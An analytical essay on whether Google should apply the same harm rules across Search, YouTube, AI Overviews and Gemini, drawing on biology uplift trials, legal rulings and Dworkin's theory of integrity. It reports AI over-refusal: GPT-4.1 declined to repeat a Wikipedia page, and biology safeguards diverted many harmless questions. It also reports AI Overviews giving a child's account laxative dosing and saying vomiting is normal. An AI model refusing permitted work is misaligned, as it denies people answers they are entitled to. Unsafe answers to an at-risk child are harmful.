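Courts and regulators outside the United States require a few of the differences between Google's rules for its services. Google must delist some pages from searches on a person's name, even when the newspaper that published them may keep them online. British law imposes stricter duties on platforms than on search engines, and Australia requires AI companions to avoid some subjects with children that search engines may cover for adults. The EU's Digital Services Act requires different procedures for different services, such as giving uploaders reasons for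 restricting their content.

For most of the content covered by Google's harm policies, these laws allow Google to apply different rules to different services but don't require it to. None of them requires Gemini to refuse an adult's lawful question about drugs while Search lists pages that answer it. Google could also apply YouTube's stricter rules to web results, though it might have to show that this was proportionate.

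The Munich ruling gives Google a reason to be more careful with text it writes than with links. Google can remedy a false summary by making it accurate, and refusing to answer is only the easiest way to avoid the risk. Gemini's rules also can't have originated with the ruling, since Google published them almost two years earlier.

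## Does it matter whether the company carries the information or writes it?

The Munich court ruled against Google largely because Google had written the AI Overviews itself. Apart from the law, writing an answer instead of linking to one could matter in two ways. It could make users more likely to cause harm, and it could make the company more to blame for the harm. Either can be true without the other. A getaway driver shares the blame for a robbery even if the robbers could easily have hired someone else. A librarian who innocently lends a poisoner the only copy of a rare book may have made the poisoning possible.

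### What does a refusal prevent?

The main argument for letting chatbots answer more freely is counterfactual availability, meaning how easily a person could have found the same information elsewhere. If the first page of search results explains something, a chatbot's refusal to explain it delays a determined person by about a minute. The refusal prevents only the additional harm people would do with the chatbot's answer. In an invented example, 1,000 people ask a question with bad intentions. Ten would succeed with the chatbot's help, and nine of those ten would succeed with a search engine alone. Refusing all 1,000 prevents only one harmful act, because the other nine would happen anyway.

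Refusals also hinder everyone who asked for a good reason. Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, hands some biology questions to a less capable model as a precaution. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut these handovers by about 85% in testing, and promised far fewer of them for everyday health questions. The earlier safeguards had evidently handed over questions from many people who posed no threat.

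The argument that the information is available elsewhere is strongest when the information is short, easy to find and easy to use. It also assumes that a person who is refused will keep looking. Someone with a long-standing plan probably will, but a teenager acting on impulse may not, so even a small obstacle could matter when the information concerns self-harm.

It is also unclear what should count as "elsewhere". If it includes other chatbots, every company can justify answering because its competitors do, and all of them will answer. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, avoids this problem by comparing the model with the tools available in 2023, when AI was much weaker.

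The usual reply is that public facts may still be hard to put together. A chatbot can gather scattered material, adapt it to one person's circumstances and explain anything they don't understand. The European Court of Justice made a similar point about searches for a person's name, which assemble a profile from already public information.

Researchers use the word "uplift" for the extra ability that a tool gives people. Anthropic describes it as help toward serious harm when people couldn't have gotten that help from other sources, such as search engines. Experts who tested Mythos Preview found that it could do weeks of reading across several disciplines in one session. Several said it helped most in the fields they knew least about, though one cautioned that they might be missing its errors there.

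### Two trials of uplift in biology

Some of the most careful measurements of uplift come from biology, where misuse could kill a great many people. Two studies published in 2026 got very different results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of people with little or no laboratory experience. Without training in the techniques, the participants attempted five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. One group could use the internet but no AI tools. The other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters.

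In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard questions and programming problems that they could complete entirely at a computer. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked either with models or without them, but not both.

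| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Time allowed | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Main measure | Completing all three core laboratory tasks | Accuracy across eight sets of tasks |
| Result with the internet only | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Result with models | 5.2% | Over 17% |

The laboratory percentages represent five people without models and four with them, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.759).

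Novices with models were about three and a half times as accurate as those without, but still got most answers wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups.

Models helped on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, both groups received the most important research paper at the start, and the group without models scored about as well as the group with them (0.58 against 0.53). Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the need to search the literature. If so, much of the models' benefit on the other tasks may have come from finding the right source, which a search engine also does. This evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for that task and the models sometimes refused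 to help with it.

### Why the results differ

In the computer-based study, a correct answer completed a task, whereas participants in the laboratory also had to handle equipment and judge by eye whether their work was going well. OpenAI's o3 model could not do physical lab work, although by early 2025 it was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026).

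Novices may also use models poorly. Hong and colleagues suggest that people without training often don't know what to ask or can't recognise a wrong answer. In the computer-based study, models alone often did better than novices using them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners.

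The laboratory trial was also too small to rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest disadvantage and a large benefit. Participants with models had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

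Some of the failures in the laboratory came from bad plans rather than poor practical skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the notebooks and chat transcripts for one task, which included a planning stage at the computer. The original analysis had found that 56 people with access to language models chose the right materials but only 12 of them succeeded, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 had used a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, which is a respectable rate for beginners.

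The models had often given bad advice at the planning stage. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written requests better, so a new trial might find more uplift. No published trial appears to have repeated the laboratory test with the 2026 models.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that lack of practical experience was never much of a safeguard. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, though diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. Their employer, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, also took part in the computer-based study and the reanalysis, so the three warnings are not independent.

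Anthropic's own tests also suggest improvement. It asked biologists with doctorates to write a plan for a difficult virology procedure, and graders counted critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for plans written with an earlier model, Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview plans were also significantly better than those from a group with only the internet, but that group had just six people. Nobody in any group produced a complete plan.

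MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic now treats several of its models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. The 2025 laboratory result should therefore not reassure anyone about the models of late 2026.

### What the trials mean for Google

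Both trials blocked AI Overviews for participants who had no access to a model, so they compared chatbots with a kind of search that many Google users no longer get by default. The gap between Gemini and today's Google Search is probably smaller, at least on questions that Search answers with a model.

Both trials also used long, difficult tasks that required people to find many facts and combine them correctly. A chatbot can add very little to a fact that fits in one sentence. The results support more caution about helping someone through a complicated dangerous project than about mentioning a dangerous subject. Gemini's written rules only partly make this distinction.

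Biology is also unusual among dangerous subjects because it requires weeks of laboratory work, so neither trial can show how much extra help a chatbot gives someone who wants to misuse a household chemical.

### Do people learn less from a summary?

A chatbot might help people finish a task while teaching them less about it. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, of the University of Pennsylvania, ran seven experiments in which more than 10,000 people researched everyday topics, such as growing vegetables, with either a chatbot or ordinary web links, then wrote advice for a friend. Those who used chatbots learned less deeply, even when both groups received identical facts, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*.

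In one of the experiments, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. According to infoDOCKET (2025), they found the chatbot users' advice less helpful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. Melumad and Yun think the effort of reading several sources and fitting them together produces deeper knowledge.

Participants' pay in the experiments did not depend on how good their advice was, as PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes. Someone with a real stake in the subject might work harder with either tool. *The calculator analogy* cites four reviews from 2025 that found generally positive effects of language models on students' achievement. Those findings and the experiments' results can both be true, because using a chatbot throughout a course is quite different from reading one summary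 and stopping.

It is unclear whether shallow learning makes chatbots safer. Melumad and Yun suggest that chatbots may be worse than web search for learning how to do things, which would reduce the uplift they give to people who want to cause harm. But someone who wants to do something dangerous only once doesn't need to learn it well, because they can return to the chatbot at each step. Shallow learning could also hurt people with no bad intentions. Someone who reads a summary about mixing two medicines may remember that it is usually safe and forget the exceptions.

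A company can't assume that the pages linked beneath a chatbot's answer will correct a mistake or supply a missing warning, because most readers don't seem to open them. When Melumad and Yun gave about 800 people a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources, only about one in four clicked on any of the links. The rest relied on the summary alone.

### Video as a different kind of help

Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach physical technique better than text can.

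These were opinions, and the trial could not measure YouTube's uplift because everyone in it could use YouTube. The opinions still cast some doubt on the idea that a company should always be strictest about what it writes. For a task that depends on technique, a video that Google merely hosts could help more than a page of text that Gemini writes. That is a good reason for YouTube to have stricter rules on dangerous instructions than Google has for web links, although Search also links to videos.

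Video can do harm without teaching anybody anything. Teenagers already knew how to put a laundry capsule in their mouths, but the Tide Pod videos could make doing it look funny, popular and survivable. A written explanation of the challenge and its risks would tempt far fewer people, which may be why Google lets Gemini give one.

Recommendations also change the question of counterfactual availability. When YouTube recommends a video to someone who didn't search for it, the question is whether they would ever have looked for it, rather than whether they would have found it elsewhere. The ten-year-old who died after TikTok showed her the "blackout challenge" could perhaps have found such a video through a search engine, but she may have had no reason to search.

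### Doing harm, allowing it and helping with it

Even if a chatbot's answer changes nothing, the company that gave it may still have done something wrong. Most people think it is worse to push a stranger into a canal than to fail to pull one out. Philosophers call this the distinction between doing and allowing, and those who judge actions only by their results tend to deny that it matters in itself.

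Google helps somebody else to do harm both when Search lists dangerous instructions and when Gemini writes them. In Search, Google does more than allow the harm, because it copies the page into its index, decides how high to rank it and shows it to the person who asked. When Gemini writes the instructions, the user still has to choose to follow them. Google's responsibility in both cases is therefore a matter of complicity, which means sharing the blame for another person's wrong.

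How complicit a helper is depends heavily on what they know, so a plan that a user reveals to a chatbot matters morally as well as legally. It also depends on how closely the help fits the plan and how easily the helper could have withheld it. Google can check its own answers far more easily than it can check every page it lists. These factors all usually favour stricter rules for chatbots, but none of them concerns who wrote the information. A shop assistant who knows what a customer is planning and sells him a printed manual is about as guilty as one who writes out the same instructions by hand.

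Authorship matters much more when the words themselves do the damage, as with a false accusation, a racist insult or an invented cure. In these cases the writer does the harm, and whoever carries the words is at most an accomplice. By this reasoning, Meta should have held its own chatbot to stricter rules than its users, but its 2025 chatbot standards let the model write claims about race that users were not allowed to post.

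Companies like Google and Meta remain responsible for their chatbots' false answers, even though a model writes them and perhaps nobody at the company would agree with them. Because no person wrote it, a false answer is less like a lie and more like a defect in a machine. But the company trained the model and offered it to the public, and the user who asked an honest question has done nothing wrong.

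Another defence is that the user would have found the information anyway. This doesn't remove the company's complicity, just as a getaway driver is still complicit if the robbers could have found another driver. But a company that refuses mainly to avoid complicity leaves other people worse off, including the nurse or novelist who needed the answer. If a refusal prevents almost no harm and the request gives no sign of bad intent, the company's wish not to be involved seems a weak reason to turn everyone away.

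The two kinds of concern conflict in a suggestion by Zhang and colleagues. They observe that a refusal prompts a determined person to look elsewhere, whereas a plausible wrong answer may waste that person's time. A company that cared only about effects might consider giving wrong answers. But its chatbot would then be lying to users, including some students and safety officers it had misjudged. A search engine that lists an unreliable page doesn't deceive anyone in the same way.

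### Apparent endorsement

People may also think that a company vouches for what it shows them. This is part of Google's argument for stricter rules for featured snippets than for links. The impression matters most for claims readers can't easily check, such as medical ones. Instructions work or fail regardless of who endorses them, though people are more likely to try instructions they trust.

About 83% of the people with models in the computer-based study tried to verify the answers, but they were still overconfident in their own work. When they said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time. People without models were right about 35% of the time when they were that certain, so the chatbots weren't the only cause of the overconfidence.

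A chatbot can also hide differences in reliability that a list of links would reveal. Anthropic's experts complained that Mythos Preview stated speculative predictions as confidently as established steps. On a results page, a reader can at least see that one claim comes from a medical journal and another from a forum.

A company can weaken the apparent endorsement with a label, as Meta required for a false story about a British royal. A label may help with a false claim if the reader notices the label, but working instructions for a bomb are just as dangerous with one.

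### A chatbot that quotes a page word for word

Suppose Gemini answers a question about a dangerous chemical by quoting three sentences from a web page and linking to it. Google wrote none of the answer, and all of its information is already on the page. It is hard to see why a stricter rule should apply to Gemini here than to a featured snippet.

When Gemini quotes a web page, Google has still made a choice, because its model selected the page and the sentences for that user and may have left out a warning. If Gemini instead reproduces a passage from its training without naming the source, a reader will take the words as Gemini's own, even though someone else wrote them.

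The user may also supply the text. When Dai and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Wikipedia's page on abortion and asked it to repeat the page, it refused, which can't have kept any information from anyone. A model that translates or simplifies a dangerous manual does add something, even though all the facts come from the manual.

No obvious point separates carrying information from writing it. A product can move by small steps from a link to a quotation, a paraphrase, a summary of several pages and finally advice for one person. Courts have to draw a line to decide who is liable, but a company writing a harm policy doesn't. It can ask what its product has added at each step and whether that makes harm more likely.

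### An AI Overview that summarises a YouTube video

Suppose a chemistry teacher uploads a demonstration of a dangerous reaction, and an AI Overview summarises it. Google hosts the video, lists it in Search and writes the summary, so it both carries and writes the same information.

If the difficult part of the reaction is the technique, the summary may be less useful than the video to someone who wants to copy it, because the summary leaves out how the teacher handles the equipment. If the difficult part is the recipe, the summary may be more useful, because it reduces twenty minutes of talk to a list of steps.

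The larger problem is that a summary can leave out the context that made its source acceptable. YouTube may have allowed the video because the teacher explained the precautions and the chemistry. If the AI Overview keeps the steps but drops that explanation, the teacher is not to blame for the omission, and Google can't defend the summary by saying that the video complied with YouTube's rules. If the summary is faithful and keeps the warnings, Google's responsibility for it is much closer to its responsibility for the video.

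### A video that YouTube recommends

When YouTube recommends a video to someone who would never have looked for it, that choice may matter more than anything a chatbot could add to an answer the person was already seeking. This makes recommended videos the hardest case for the view that what matters is whether the company wrote the material, because YouTube didn't write the video and may know only what its software has inferred about it.

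YouTube designs the system that recommends videos and can see which kinds it promotes, although the company can reasonably say that the uploader made the video and that it doesn't deliberately choose which viewer sees each video. It could also stop recommending a video of a dangerous stunt, as it already does with borderline material, while leaving it up for people who search for it by name.

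## Should a company's rules be consistent across its products?

People who call a company inconsistent may want any of three things. They may want the same outcome everywhere, so that if YouTube removes a video of a dangerous stunt, Search stops listing pages about it and Gemini won't describe it. They may want the same principles behind every rule, even when the outcomes differ. Or they may want the same procedure, so that anyone affected by a decision on any product gets notice, an explanation and a chance to appeal.

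A company can meet one of these demands and fail the others. Google could ban a subject from every product for a different bad reason in each case, or it could have excellent principles but no appeals process. The demand for the same reasons across products has the best arguments, but it is also the easiest to fake.

### Why people want consistency

The oldest argument for consistency is that like cases deserve like treatment. If two people publish the same instructions, one as a video and the other as a web page, it seems unfair for Google to punish the first person and send readers to the second. But it is hard to decide what makes two cases alike. YouTube may recommend the video to a 13-year-old who was watching something else, while few people will find the web page without looking for it. Google should therefore treat the two alike unless it can point to a relevant difference between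 them.

Creators also need to know what they may make. Rich, who runs CyberCPU Tech, risked losing the channel over his Windows tutorials, according to It's FOSS. He complained that "we have no idea what topics we can make videos on". PC Gamer reports that many creators censor parts of their own videos to avoid trouble. *Digital constitutionalism* (Suzor, 2016) argues that people should judge platforms by the values of the rule of law, including whether their rules are fairly stable and equally applied. Suzor considers these values foreign to contract law, which governs most dealings between platforms and their users.

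Most of this concerns consistency within YouTube. Someone who only uploads videos has little need to know what Gemini refuses. But a single chemistry lesson can appear on YouTube and in search results, serve as a source for an AI Overview and earn advertising money, so its maker may have to deal with four sets of rules.

A ban on one product may also achieve little if another product allows the same material. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) recounts that Pinterest acted against anti-vaccine misinformation, but its users could still link to the same material on other companies' platforms that had left it up. X had a similar problem between its own company's products, because people could make an image in the separate Grok app and post it on X.

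How much a gap like this matters depends on the purpose of the ban. If YouTube removes a stunt video so that nobody can learn how to do the stunt, the ban fails because people can still learn it through Search. If the aim is to avoid making the stunt look popular to people who never asked about it, a link that somebody has to search for hardly matters.

The most persuasive argument for consistency is that a company writes the rules for both its users and its own model, and may go easier on itself. Meta did this when its standards let its chatbot write racial claims that users could not post. Outsiders rarely agree on what a speech rule should be, but they can still see when a company has excused itself from its own rule. They also have few other ways to hold it to account. Public Knowledge's *Policy Primer for Free Expression and Content Moderation* (2025) describes users who lost accounts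 or income as having "no recourse and no alternatives", because many platforms face little competition.

### Dworkin's checkerboard laws

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known argument for this kind of consistency in *Law's Empire* (1986). He asked why people dislike what he called checkerboard laws, which settle a moral disagreement by splitting the difference arbitrarily. Crowe's *Dworkin on the Value of Integrity* describes one of Dworkin's examples, in which a Parliament divided over abortion makes it a crime only for women born in even years. Each side might prefer this to losing altogether, yet almost everyone finds such a law objectionable.

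Dworkin's explanation was that the state lacks integrity, because it can justify half of the law only with a principle that it must reject to justify the other half. Westmoreland (1991) notes in *Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism* that Dworkin also objected to separate laws that each make sense alone but that nobody could defend together. A company with six sets of rules risks the same problem.

Meta's 2025 rules on race seem to fail Dworkin's test. To justify banning users from posting claims about a race's intelligence, Meta has to hold that such claims do enough harm to outweigh people's freedom to make them, but it has to deny this to justify letting its chatbot write them on request. Meta could reply that a chat has one reader while a post may have thousands. That would be a reason for treating them differently, but an awkward one, because Meta is itself the author of what its chatbot writes.

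Google's rules on explosives pass Dworkin's test more easily, because the test allows different outcomes as long as the same principles can justify them all. Google can say that people should be able to find what is on the web, but that it won't store, promote or pay for videos that teach people to hurt others. Someone who disagrees can still recognise this as a single position.

### Does the argument apply to a company?

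Dworkin was writing about states, and his argument relies on things that only states do. Waldron (2019), in *The Rise and Decline of Integrity*, traces the argument to the state's claim to a monopoly on coercion. Dworkin thought a state could justify this claim only if its citizens had an obligation to obey, and that they could have such an obligation only in a community that lives by shared principles. Waldron finds gaps in this reasoning even for states. The original argument doesn't apply to Google, because Google can't jail anyone and watching the same videos doesn't give its users any particular obligations to each other.

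A later version applies more easily. In 2011 Dworkin imagined a parent deciding whether to make a child keep a promise to a sibling. The parent has to consider how they handled similar cases before, because children are entitled to fair play and fair notice. YouTube has much less authority over an uploader than a parent has over a child, but it also enforces rules on people who didn't write them, and it can close a channel that somebody depends on for a living.

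Crowe's own theory requires even less. He thinks integrity is valuable only as a means to something else, and compares it to drafting a policy statement for a political party. The writer's job is to make the statement fit the party's principles. Google has published principles too, such as open access to information and the avoidance of real-world harm, so its product rules ought to fit them. But Crowe adds that if the party's leaders merely wanted something politically expedient, fitting its principles would have no such value. The same would be true for a company that wrote its rules mainly to keep advertisers and avoid bad headlines.

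Kate Klonick, a law professor, has compared Facebook's speech rules to common law, which judges build up case by case. According to the law blog Balkinization (2018), the comparison is appealing partly because it implies "a certain conceptual and normative integrity" in how the rules develop. Google's rules also developed case by case, but the cases included an advertising boycott, two mass shootings and a pandemic. Dworkin likened judges to authors who take turns writing chapters of one novel. Waldron asks why the law isn't more like a collection of short stories, and Google's rulebooks look more like that than like a novel.

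Westmoreland objects that justice alone can condemn checkerboard laws, without a separate virtue of integrity. Likewise, the main problem with Meta's exception was the racism, and Meta could have become consistent by letting users post the same paragraph. Inconsistency is good evidence that a company has made a mistake, but it doesn't show which rule is wrong.

States also vary their own rules from place to place. *Territorial Discrimination, Equal Protection, and Self-Determination* notes that zoning laws, municipal ordinances and local option laws, which let a town or county decide a matter for itself, are very common in the United States. Few people would call a town unprincipled for allowing a bar on the main street but not beside a school. Google's product rules can work like zoning if Google can explain why it draws each line where it does. But the same article notes that arbitrary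 boundaries have made "tremendous differences to the lives of innocent people", so a particular line isn't justified just because such lines are common.

### Why the rules should differ

Products serve different purposes and different people. If a council runs a public library that lends a book on poisons and a primary school where no teacher would read that book aloud, it would be odd to call the council hypocritical.

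Tarleton Gillespie, the media scholar who called platforms "custodians of the internet", argues that moderation is central to what platforms offer. If he is right, applying Search's rules to YouTube would make it a different product, probably one that fewer people wanted. He defines platforms as services that host and organise other people's content, which they didn't produce but have to moderate. Urman and colleagues apply this definition to search engines. Gemini doesn't fit it because it produces its own text, so advice on moderating other people's content may not suit a chatbot.

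Users don't seem to regard moderation as a simple choice between strict and lenient. In August 2022, Urman and colleagues asked 398 American adults what search engines should do about websites with misleading content, and about content that some users might find offensive:

| What the search engine does | Misleading content | Offensive content |
|---|---|---|
| Warns users about it | 84% support, 10% oppose | 85% support, 8% oppose |
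| Shows it to fewer people | 64% support, 22% oppose | 54% support, 32% oppose |
| Removes it from results | 58% support, 30% oppose | 43% support, 41% oppose |

The survey covered only search, so it can't show whether the same people would want stricter rules for YouTube or Gemini. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as misleading or offensive. Those who believed search engines were independent of political and business influence were more likely to support removing results or reducing their reach. Public support for strict rules might therefore increase if a company gave honest reasons for them, but the correlation doesn't prove this.

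The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that no fact is simply private or public, because whether it may be shared depends on the context. She calls this theory of privacy contextual integrity. If a patient tells her doctor that she is pregnant, whether the doctor may pass this on depends on who would receive it and on the terms on which the patient shared it. The doctor may normally tell a specialist but not the patient's employer.

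Nissenbaum was writing about personal information, so extending her theory to dangerous instructions is only an analogy. It works fairly well for search and video, because people have had about twenty years to form expectations of them. It works less well for chatbots, because the norms are still forming and the companies are doing much to shape them.

Context can also vary within a single product. A worried parent and a child in crisis can type the same words into the same search engine or chatbot. Nissenbaum's theory supports paying attention to the person and the situation, and a separate rulebook for each product does that only roughly.

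### One rulebook for a dominant company

If Google imposed the same outcome everywhere, each mistake would do more harm. Douek described a version of this danger in coordination between companies. Since PhotoDNA appeared in 2009, companies have shared digital fingerprints of known child abuse images so that each can block copies. They later built a similar database for terrorist material. If one member wrongly adds a file, the others may remove it too, and the uploader may never find out who made the mistake.

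Even a list of child abuse images can cause problems. In 2008, a British watchdog added the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions to its list. Internet providers then blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most people in Britain were temporarily unable to edit Wikipedia.

Douek also fears that identical rules create a false impression that several companies reached the same view independently. That is much less of a problem inside one company, since Google's ownership of YouTube is public. But a single error could still spread across products, and Google's size makes that problem worse. Suppose Google wrongly classified a harm-reduction forum as promoting drugs. Under a common rule, the forum could lose its place in search results, its YouTube channel and its advertising income, and Gemini could stop citing it. Under the present rules, it might lose the advertising income but stay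 in the search results.

Douek thinks cooperation between companies can help, with proper oversight, when content is illegal, fairly easy to define and hard to detect without expensive tools. When content is lawful and people disagree about it, she wants companies to make and justify their rules "openly and on their own". Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, describes this as a choice between centralized and distributed moderation.

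A company can apply some rules to all its products and vary others. Google should remove child abuse imagery from every product. For lawful videos and pages about drugs, it can set a different rule for each product, provided that its reasons are consistent with one another.

Products can also share tools and still respond differently. Douek describes JustPaste.it, a site that one man in Poland ran and that Islamic State supporters used for propaganda. He could have removed everything in Arabic, but joining the companies' database let him remove propaganda more selectively. Similarly, Google could give AI Overviews the crisis detection that AI Mode already has without making the two features give the same answers.

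### A tutorial on avoiding a Microsoft account

Google's products now seem consistent in allowing instructions for installing Windows 11 without a Microsoft account. YouTube has restored Rich's tutorial on it, and no rule for Search or Gemini obviously excludes the same instructions. But Google could also have achieved consistency by removing every such page from Search, which would have been much worse than the inconsistency.

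Requiring a company to apply the same reasons across its products identifies the mistake more precisely. If the video risked serious physical harm or death, as YouTube said, Google would have to explain why it was willing to send searchers to the same instructions.

A better reason might be that the tutorial helps people get round a software maker's terms. YouTube bans videos that show how to get unauthorized access to content that people normally pay for. Google could defend being stricter there than in Search, because YouTube may share advertising revenue with the video's creator. But someone who installs Windows without an account may well have paid for it, so the reason doesn't fit this video. If the tutorial had shown how to use Windows without paying, YouTube could reasonably have removed it while Search went on listing similar pages, even if Google had to apply the same reasons to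 both products.

YouTube should give uploaders more procedural protection than Search gives websites, because a strike can end a channel. In 2018, civil society groups introduced the Santa Clara Principles, one of the first comprehensive attempts to make platforms accountable for such decisions. Yet YouTube restored Rich's videos while Low End Mac reported that Greg Hrutkay was still waiting. It is hard to think of a principle that would justify treating such similar cases differently on the same product.

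A formal appeal would be excessive when Gemini refuses a request, because the user doesn't lose a livelihood, only an answer. Google could still make sure that Gemini gives the true reason for the refusal, including whether a rule or a technical fault caused it.

### A laxative dose after searches about weight loss

In a harder example, a tester on a child's account searched for extreme weight loss tips and got laxative dosage guidance from an AI Overview, while AI Mode urged medical help. In another series of searches that showed signs of an eating disorder, an AI Overview told a tester that it is "completely normal to feel better after vomiting", according to Common Sense Media.

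Requiring the same outcome from every product would do harm when people look up a laxative dose. The dose is on the packet, and most people who look it up are probably just constipated. Hiding it everywhere would deprive them of useful information, and telling them all to seek emergency care would teach them to ignore Google's warnings. Google can reasonably keep a link to the manufacturer's leaflet in its search results and a pharmacist's video on YouTube.

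The difference between the two model-written answers is much harder to defend. Google is cautious because the searcher may be in danger, which is just as true in an AI Overview as in AI Mode. Both features write answers for the same child on the same site. The AI Overview failed because it lacked the earlier messages that AI Mode used, but this doesn't justify the failure, because Google chose to let AI Overviews answer questions about laxatives without that context.

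Google could fix this without profiling everyone's searches. AI Overviews could leave out doses of medicines that people often misuse to lose weight, or give them only with a warning and a helpline number. Nissenbaum's theory gives a reason to be wary of profiling, since someone who looks up a diet may not expect that search to affect a later answer about medicine.

Common Sense Media argues that offering crisis resources to someone who doesn't need them causes no harm, though the studies it cites are about suicide. If that is also true of eating disorders, Google can add a helpline on much weaker evidence than it would need to withhold an answer. AI Overviews and AI Mode could still differ, with AI Overviews showing everyone the same short warning and AI Mode responding to what the person had said.

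Google should maintain one list of helpline numbers for all its products. Both features sometimes recommended an eating disorder helpline that closed in 2023, and there is no good reason for any product to do that.

Using the same procedure across products does little for a 15-year-old who is hiding an eating disorder. They are unlikely to appeal against a missing AI Overview. A notice explaining that Google suspects an eating disorder might frighten them, or reveal the disorder to someone who shares the computer. Google can protect them better by testing its products beforehand.

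### What the company would publish and test

A company that agreed to base its rules on the same reasons across its products would start with a single list of harms for all of them. It could build on Common Sense Media's list of severe harms to children, which covers suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation (including deepfakes), disordered eating, access to dangerous substances, and answers that reinforce delusions. Google already has the beginnings of a shared list in its search guidelines, which set a higher standard for pages on topics that could significantly affect people's health, finances or safety.

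For each harm, the company would publish the threshold at which each product acts and the reason for it. An invented entry for medicines that people misuse to lose weight might look like this:

| Product | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Web results | List medical pages; add a helpline box if the query suggests a crisis | The user asked and can compare sources |
| YouTube | Allow medical information; remove videos that encourage misuse; recommend neither to children | YouTube chooses videos for people who did not ask |
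| AI Overviews | Give no dose without a warning and a helpline | Google writes the answer without knowing about earlier searches |
| AI Mode and Gemini | Give adults the usual dose; offer crisis support instead if the conversation suggests misuse | Google writes the answer and can use the conversation |

Outsiders could disagree with any of these thresholds, but they could also test Google's reasons by applying them to its other products. If a reason fits several products equally well but Google applies it to only one, it is probably an excuse. For example, if Google says people trust a highlighted passage more than a link, its rules for AI Overviews need to be at least as strict as those for featured snippets. Google would also have to explain why a user's clear intent counts for more in Search than in Gemini.

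The company would then put matched questions to all its products and check each response against that product's published threshold. The responses would not have to match each other. The company would have to repeat each question many times, because answers vary between attempts. Google says the last stage of its policy process is to launch, test and refine each policy, so this comparison would fit there. The company could also run harmful videos through YouTube's classifiers without publishing them, which would avoid a problem that outside researchers have.

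The company would also need to share corrections across its products. Douek argues that companies that centralise removals should centralise remedies too, so that a person doesn't have to challenge the same decision on every platform. If YouTube learns from an appeal that a classifier misjudged a video, Google should correct the error in every other product that uses the classifier.

### Costs and objections

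Testing on this scale is expensive. Putting 500 questions to five products 20 times each produces 50,000 responses in one language, and the company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed a model. Software could grade most of the responses, but people would need to check the hard ones. A small company could not afford this, and Douek warns that strict standards can keep new competitors out of a market. Expecting such testing only of the largest companies would be more reasonable.

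Publishing thresholds also helps people evade them. Google could limit this by explaining its rules but keeping the test questions secret, although that would make the results somewhat harder for outsiders to check.

A numerical target can make failure look acceptable. Common Sense Media calculates that a product that met its 95% threshold could still miss about 1,900 Americans a year who go on to die by suicide. The figure is rough because it assumes that all of them first make a search that reveals their risk. Even so, a company should keep working on the problem after it reaches the target.

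The company might also write its reasons afterwards to justify rules it had adopted for other motives. *Actually Existing Platform Self-Constraint, Up to a Point* discusses a similar worry that Meta's Oversight Board could insulate Meta from criticism by creating the appearance of oversight. Letting independent auditors choose some of the questions and publish the results would make such after-the-fact justification harder, though not impossible.

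Openness could even push a company towards the same outcome on every product. If Google published a list of things that Search shows and Gemini refuses, journalists would write about it, and the quickest way to end the story would be to remove the pages from Search. When Twitter, Facebook and Google removed accounts linked to Chinese campaigns against the Hong Kong protests, only Twitter released its data, and according to Douek it then took most of the criticism for mistakes. A company that published its reasons would have to be willing to defend differences between its products when people found them, and Google's handling of election questions suggests that Google might prefer to stop answering.
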